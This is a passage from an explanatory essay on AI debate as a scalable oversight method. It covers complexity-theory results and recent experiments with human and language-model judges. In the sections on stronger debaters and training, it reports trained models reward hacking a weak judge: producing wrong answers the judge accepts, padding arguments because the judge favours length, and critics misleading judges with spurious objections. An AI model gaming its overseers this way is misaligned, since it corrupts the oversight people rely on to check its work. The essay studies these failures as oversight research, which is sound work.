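Only the random tests meet both targets, but the reliability figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is. If the full multiplication were half as tiring as assumed, it would meet both targets too.

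For an algorithmic judge, the procedure counts as an interactive proof if the judge runs in polynomial time and accepts true claims measurably more often than false ones. For a person, the condition on c is the hard one to meet, because it must hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the AI model gives accurate answers but presents them in a way the person is likely to misread. An average success rate from a group of volunteers would not establish that, and nobody has measured c for people. The formal model also covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

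Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with language models in both roles. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about graduate-level science, it accepted 67% of the right first answers and 15% of the wrong ones without change. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval no longer indicated that an answer was right. These simulations don't test the theorems, because Haiku chose its own questions and carried out no prescribed checks.

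Mistakes by the judge also matter when there are two debaters. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who showed that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Repeating the debate can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### The classifier that saw a few pixels

The earliest experiment, on handwritten digits, used a judge between H and a person. The image classifier was fixed in advance and gave the same verdict on the same pixels, like H, but it made mistakes. Irving and colleagues ran the game with six revealed pixels, as described earlier, and also with four. The first column of percentages shows how often the classifier named the right digit from random pixels. The others show how often the honest debater won:

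| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar commits to one digit | Debate, liar doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge, so they played close to optimally. When the judge saw two fewer pixels, its accuracy on random pixels fell by 11 points. The honest debater's win rate fell by less than 4 points if the liar had committed to a digit, but by almost 15 if it hadn't. This supports the theory's claim that a short debate can settle a large question only if the debaters can't change their answers halfway through.

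The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only non-blank pixels. An honest debater could have refuted "8" by showing a blank pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it. In the PSPACE theorem, H always lets the honest debater make the decisive objection. The experiment doesn't test whether debate helps a judge reason, since this judge lacked information.

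### A second debater against a single adviser

Later experiments compared debate with a single adviser, who argues for one answer while the judge may ask questions. Most early ones used questions about a long text that only the debaters could read. Two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people didn't help. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate between skilled people beat a single adviser, and Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between language models helped weaker judges. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

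The polynomial-time judge H can read the whole question and lacks only the computing power to answer it. A human judge who can't see the text also lacks information, so debate may help simply because the debaters quote the relevant lines. In that case, the debate tests the search for evidence more than the judging of arguments.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on questions outside their expertise, with no hidden text, in five versions of the experiment. Each participant chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, read an argument, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 spoke three times each, in at most 100 words.

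The share of people who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong statement in half the sessions, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This supports the analogy's basic claim that two opposing debaters help a judge more than one adviser does. It also shows that debate can overcome some belief bias. But 42% of the judges were still wrong after the debate, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

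Combining judges helped a little. Weighted votes by small groups were right 65.3% of the time after a debate. If each judge were right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would need about 70 judges to be right 90% of the time, the target Barnes and colleagues had set for a single judge. But people's mistakes aren't independent when they share a false belief, and on a question that fools most people, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

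When language models acted as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. That drop doesn't fit the analogy. In the theory, debate can never reduce what H can decide, because H could ignore the transcript and answer the question alone, but a weak judge may not know when to do this.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined what the judge does with an objection. One model proposed a program or the solution to a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the proposal was right. The judge could see the whole task. The table gives the gain over a single adviser, in points on a score that counts right and wrong proposals equally. It also shows, for correct verdicts, how often the judge had checked the matter for itself:

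| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, with adviser | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 7 to 14 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | None | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | None | 67% | 53% |

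In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right proposals from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, the pattern fits the theory, in which Bob helps by directing H to a step that H then checks. Opposition seems to matter more than extra text, since adding a second adviser instead of a critic didn't close the gap on the programming tasks.

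### More rounds

Each additional statement should let H decide more problems, but when Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the proposal and the critic's first response, the judges' scores didn't measurably change in the three pairs where debate helped. In those pairs, 94–99% of the verdicts stayed the same.

The tasks need only two statements, so this result doesn't test the theory. As in the earlier circuit debate, a critic can refute a wrong program by naming a single input, provided the judge can work out what the output should be. Testing the effect of rounds would require a question that a single objection can't settle.

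In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When they weakened the judge further, the trained model learned to exploit it faster, but adding a round in which Alice answered Bob's criticism compensated for this. That result agrees with the holiday example, in which a judge who overlooks the passport needs a longer debate.

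The debates in these 2026 experiments are all much shorter than those the PSPACE theorem relies on. They have at most three turns per side, whereas a halving debate about a million-step computation needs 20 rounds, and the judge could lose track in any of them.

### Stronger debaters

If both debaters play optimally before the judge H, the honest one always wins, so making both debaters stronger should bring the verdicts closer to the truth. Khan and colleagues (2024) found some support for this, as judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. But the judge stays the same while the debaters improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Elasky and colleagues, compared four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. In all four, the success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

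Training is a harder test, because it rewards the debaters for finding whatever wins. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the judge scored Alice's solution alone. In the baseline, the scores kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. When Bob criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. At its best, the model trained by debate solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The larger benefit was that the debate model stayed accurate as training went on, which matters when nobody has the correct answers needed to tell when to stop.

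This result supports the claim that a truthful objection can protect a weak judge, but the method depended on limiting the length of the criticism, a restriction that H would never need. In early trials without the limit, Bob's replies grew much longer and he won almost every debate, even though many of Alice's solutions were right. The judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to exploiting the judge by default unless the rules prevent it. In concurrent work on easier mathematics problems, Wells and colleagues also found that the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, although the solutions became more accurate.

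Kenton and colleagues kept the game balanced by limiting each criticism to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can also stop Bob from explaining a real mistake clearly enough for the judge.

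## What can results about worst cases and unlimited growth show about real oversight?

The theorems about debate describe how the work grows as questions get longer without limit, on the hardest questions of each length. A real debate has a fixed limit, such as 150 words or three turns a side, and its judge has a deadline and a single question, which usually isn't the hardest of its kind. A theorem can therefore be true without being much use to that judge.

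### What growth leaves out

Complexity theorists call polynomial time efficient and exponential time inefficient. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, defends this convention but acknowledges an objection. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one that takes n^10000 steps. On a question of a billion symbols, the exponential algorithm takes about 22,000 steps and the polynomial one takes 10^90,000. The polynomial algorithm is faster only on questions longer than about 30 trillion symbols, and neither algorithm could finish on a question that long.

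He answers that such algorithms are rare. In practice, polynomial algorithms have turned out to be fast and exponential ones slow so often that theorists became comfortable treating the two distinctions as the same. He doesn't consider the question settled, and he lists the empirical status of claims about unlimited growth among the questions that need philosophical analysis.

Debate has no comparable track record, and its polynomial bounds can still be enormous. Suppose a problem in PSPACE needs n^10 bits of memory. For a question of 1,000 bits, a snapshot of the program's memory takes 10^30 bits, and a halving debate may need 10^30 rounds. Even a constant bound can be too large. The protocol for random steps needed about 20 million human answers to settle a dispute, however long the computation. At a minute per answer, one person would need about 170 years of full-time work.

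### Why every finite list of questions is easy

Complexity classes don't describe how hard a single question is. For a question like "Is this contract fair?", either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer in one step, although nobody may know which.

The same trick works for any finite list of questions, because a program can store the answers and look them up. A table for every yes-or-no question of up to 100 bits would hold about 2.5 × 10^30 answers. Nobody could build it, but it is finite, so the problem of answering those questions is in P.

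Aaronson applies this to conversation. He assumes that two people would never realistically exchange more than 10^20 bits before one decided that the other was conscious. A table could list every possible conversation of that length and the reply a particular person would give at each point. A program using this table could imitate the person perfectly, though the table wouldn't fit in the observable universe. He also questions whether it makes sense to extend such a test to conversations of unlimited length, since people's capacity for conversation is finite. The same doubt applies to a human judge of debates.

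On any finite list of questions, all the proposals in Hubinger's ranking tie, because each reaches at least P. The PSPACE theorem also becomes trivial, since it lets us choose the judge, and we could choose one that has the answers stored and ignores the debaters.

The protocol in the proof is still useful for questions of a fixed size. A debate that halves the disputed steps each round takes 30 rounds to narrow a billion steps to one. For a question of a given size, the resource bounds in the proof are therefore more informative than the name of the complexity class.

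### People and polynomial time

In a comment on Hubinger's 2020 post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that he can solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, although the general problem is NP-complete. He added that he can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

Small satisfiability puzzles are easy. If each condition contains three different variables, it fails for only one in eight possible assignments. Seven conditions can rule out at most seven-eighths of the assignments, so a puzzle with seven or fewer conditions always has a solution. Multiplying a trillion numbers at one per second would take about 32,000 years, even if the multiplications didn't get slower as the product grew.

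Shah concluded that complexity classes limit how resource use grows with problem size, whereas people have limited resources. Modelling a person as a polynomial-time algorithm therefore overestimates them by assuming unlimited patience with long, easy tasks, and underestimates them by ignoring the small instances of hard problems that people solve all the time.

### Hard questions and typical questions

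A problem's complexity class depends on its hardest questions, which may be rare. Some large numbers are very hard to factor, but about 88% of 600-digit numbers are divisible by at least one of the 25 primes below 100, so trying those primes finds a factor.

The PSPACE theorem guarantees the right verdict on every question, typical or hard. The claim that a fast judge needs the debaters is weaker. If P is smaller than PSPACE, no fast judge can answer every question in a PSPACE-complete problem alone, but one may still answer almost all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that debate would improve the verdicts on the questions people usually ask.

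Hard cases matter more when an opponent can look for them. A dishonest debater has reason to steer toward them, as in the obfuscated argument about primes. If a method works on typical questions but fails on rare ones, training may reward debaters for finding the rare ones. This is a good reason to want worst-case guarantees for oversight, even if most questions are easy.

### Can a physical machine be an optimal debater?

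Under Hubinger's post, the researcher Daniel Filan argued that the theorems don't cover any system that anyone could build. His argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, debate, amplification and similar proposals would solve problems outside P.
3. So nobody can build a machine that follows an equilibrium policy.
4. Existing arguments for the safety of these proposals are about equilibrium policies.
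5. So those arguments don't show that a machine trained in these ways would be safe.

Shah replied that P in these proofs stands for what a person can do. With that meaning, the first step becomes "Nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't solve", which is much less plausible. Filan had read the post literally. Shah answered that if people can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing outside it, then machines can never solve a problem that people can't, so one of the two assumptions must be dropped.

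Filan was willing to accept that AI gives at most a polynomial speedup over people, but that limit still allows very large speedups. A speedup of n³ on a question of a million symbols is a factor of 10^18. For the same reason, complexity theory gives little support to the idea that AI can't become far more capable than people.

The first step also needs correcting. Another reader pointed out that a laptop can solve small instances of problems outside P, and Filan explained that he meant what machines can do in practice. The claim therefore has to be about how running time grows with the size of the question. But then P is probably the wrong class, because a large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time and no known ordinary algorithm can.

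Aaronson proposes a more careful assumption, that no physical process can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. That is enough for Filan's argument, because debaters who played optimally on every PSPACE problem could also solve every NP-complete one. The assumption also implies that P differs from NP, and so from PSPACE. Aaronson and John Watrous showed how much optimal play demands when they proved that, in one model of time travel, a computer that could send data back in time could solve exactly the problems in PSPACE in polynomial time.

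Whether the second step holds depends on the proposal. Filan noted that it assumes PSPACE isn't contained in P, which nobody has proved. The argument needs no such assumption for market making or for amplification with trees of exponential depth, because both reach EXP, which is known to be larger than P. The step is false for doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater needs only polynomial time.

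The third step holds only for a machine that plays optimally at every length. A laptop can play the quantified-formula game perfectly with 30 variables, because there are only about a billion assignments to try. With 300 variables there are about 10^90, so trying them all is impossible. Even a proof that P differs from PSPACE wouldn't show at what length perfect play becomes impossible for a given machine.

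The fourth step was accurate for the theorems in Hubinger's ranking. Later work limits the honest debater's computing power but still assumes that the debater follows the right strategy.

Filan's conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that the PSPACE theorem alone doesn't show that any trained debater is safe. The lack of a guarantee isn't evidence that a system is dangerous, though. Hubinger agreed that arguments about equilibrium may not apply to real models, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals, because it only means that someone has to find guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium.

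### The comparison with convergence proofs

Shah still thought the theorems were worth having, and compared them to convergence proofs for reinforcement learning. Some simple learning algorithms provably reach the best possible policy if they have unlimited memory, computing power and data. The proof no longer applies once engineers replace the memory with a neural network and make other changes, but Shah still trusts an algorithm more if it was derived from one that has such a proof.

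This is reasonable, within limits. If an algorithm fails even with unlimited resources, more resources won't fix it. Similarly, if a liar can beat the honest debater when both play perfectly, better training will only make the liar better at winning. The earlier circuit debate has this fault if Bob must name his input before he sees Alice's circuit.

The debate theorem shows only that the best policy would be honest. Showing that training reaches that policy would take a convergence proof. Irving and colleagues know of no theory that explains why self-play should settle on optimal play, and they describe a cycle that could prevent it. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions sometimes prevents such cycles. The first version of the Go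 program AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did not.

Knowing which complexity class debate reaches also doesn't show whether a particular protocol works. The halving debate, for example, fails on random simulations, although debate still reaches PSPACE. Irving and colleagues found the problem by asking how the debate would go.

For this reason, Shah finds some of the proofs more convincing than others. In the proof for debate, two players narrow a disagreement until the judge can settle it, which is also why people expect debate to work in practice. Many of the proofs for amplification and market making simulate a Turing machine one step at a time, and he doesn't expect real systems to work that way.

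Irving gives another reason to care about complexity classes. People are unreliable, so a method that reaches a higher class should, other things being equal, help them more in noticing problems with an AI system. Other things are rarely equal, though, and Irving doubts that "market making reaches R" is the right theorem once practical obstacles are considered, though he has no formal model of this.

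### When limited players behave differently

Game theory shows that limited debaters don't always behave like slightly worse versions of unlimited ones. Aaronson describes a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of a known number of rounds. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

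In a prisoner's dilemma repeated 100 times, players with unlimited memory defect in every round. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first. Each gets 100 points instead of the 300 they would get by always cooperating. But in 1985 Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium if neither player has enough memory to count the rounds.

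Other results still hold under such limits. Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs can't "agree to disagree", and Aaronson showed that this is true even when they can exchange only a limited amount of information. Whether a theorem about ideal players also holds for limited ones has to be worked out case by case.

Whether an honest debater with limited computing power can win depends on the rules of the debate. It may lose a recursive debate to an obfuscated argument, but it has a winning strategy in doubly-efficient debate.

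The PSPACE theorem can't help with some of these choices. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the internal values a neural network computes, from earlier turns. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can already work out everything about the game, so it is the same with or without this access.

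The theorem also ignores how much capacity a model needs to argue. Irving and colleagues worry that a model may need more capacity to defend an answer than to give it. Systems trained by debate would then be weaker than others of the same size, and developers would have less reason to use the method.

### Which inferences hold

| Inference | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| If both debaters play optimally, a suitable judge gets every question in a PSPACE problem right, including typical ones | Yes |
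| If a liar can win under optimal play, better training won't make the protocol safe | Yes |
| No polynomial-time model can be optimal at every length under market making | Yes, because P is smaller than EXP |
| Debate lets a fast judge solve problems that it couldn't solve alone | Only if P is smaller than PSPACE |
| Two debaters let a fast judge settle problems that one written proof couldn't | Only if NP is smaller than PSPACE |
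| Trained debaters will be honest because optimal ones are | Only if training gets close to optimal play, and nearly optimal debaters are nearly always honest |
| Debate is affordable because its costs are polynomial | Only if the powers and constants are small |
| A method in a higher class does better on a particular question | No, because any single question is in P |
| Debate will improve verdicts on typical questions because some PSPACE questions are hard | No, because typical questions may be easy |
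| Debate is unsafe because no machine can play optimally at every length | No, because a missing guarantee doesn't show that the method fails |

The longer a debate is, the closer to optimal a debater must play to catch lies at the same rate. In the earlier example, a Bob who picked the right half 99% of the time caught the lie in only 37% of 100-round debates. Over 20 rounds, he would catch it about 82% of the time. To catch it 90% of the time over 100 rounds, he would have to pick correctly about 99.9% of the time.
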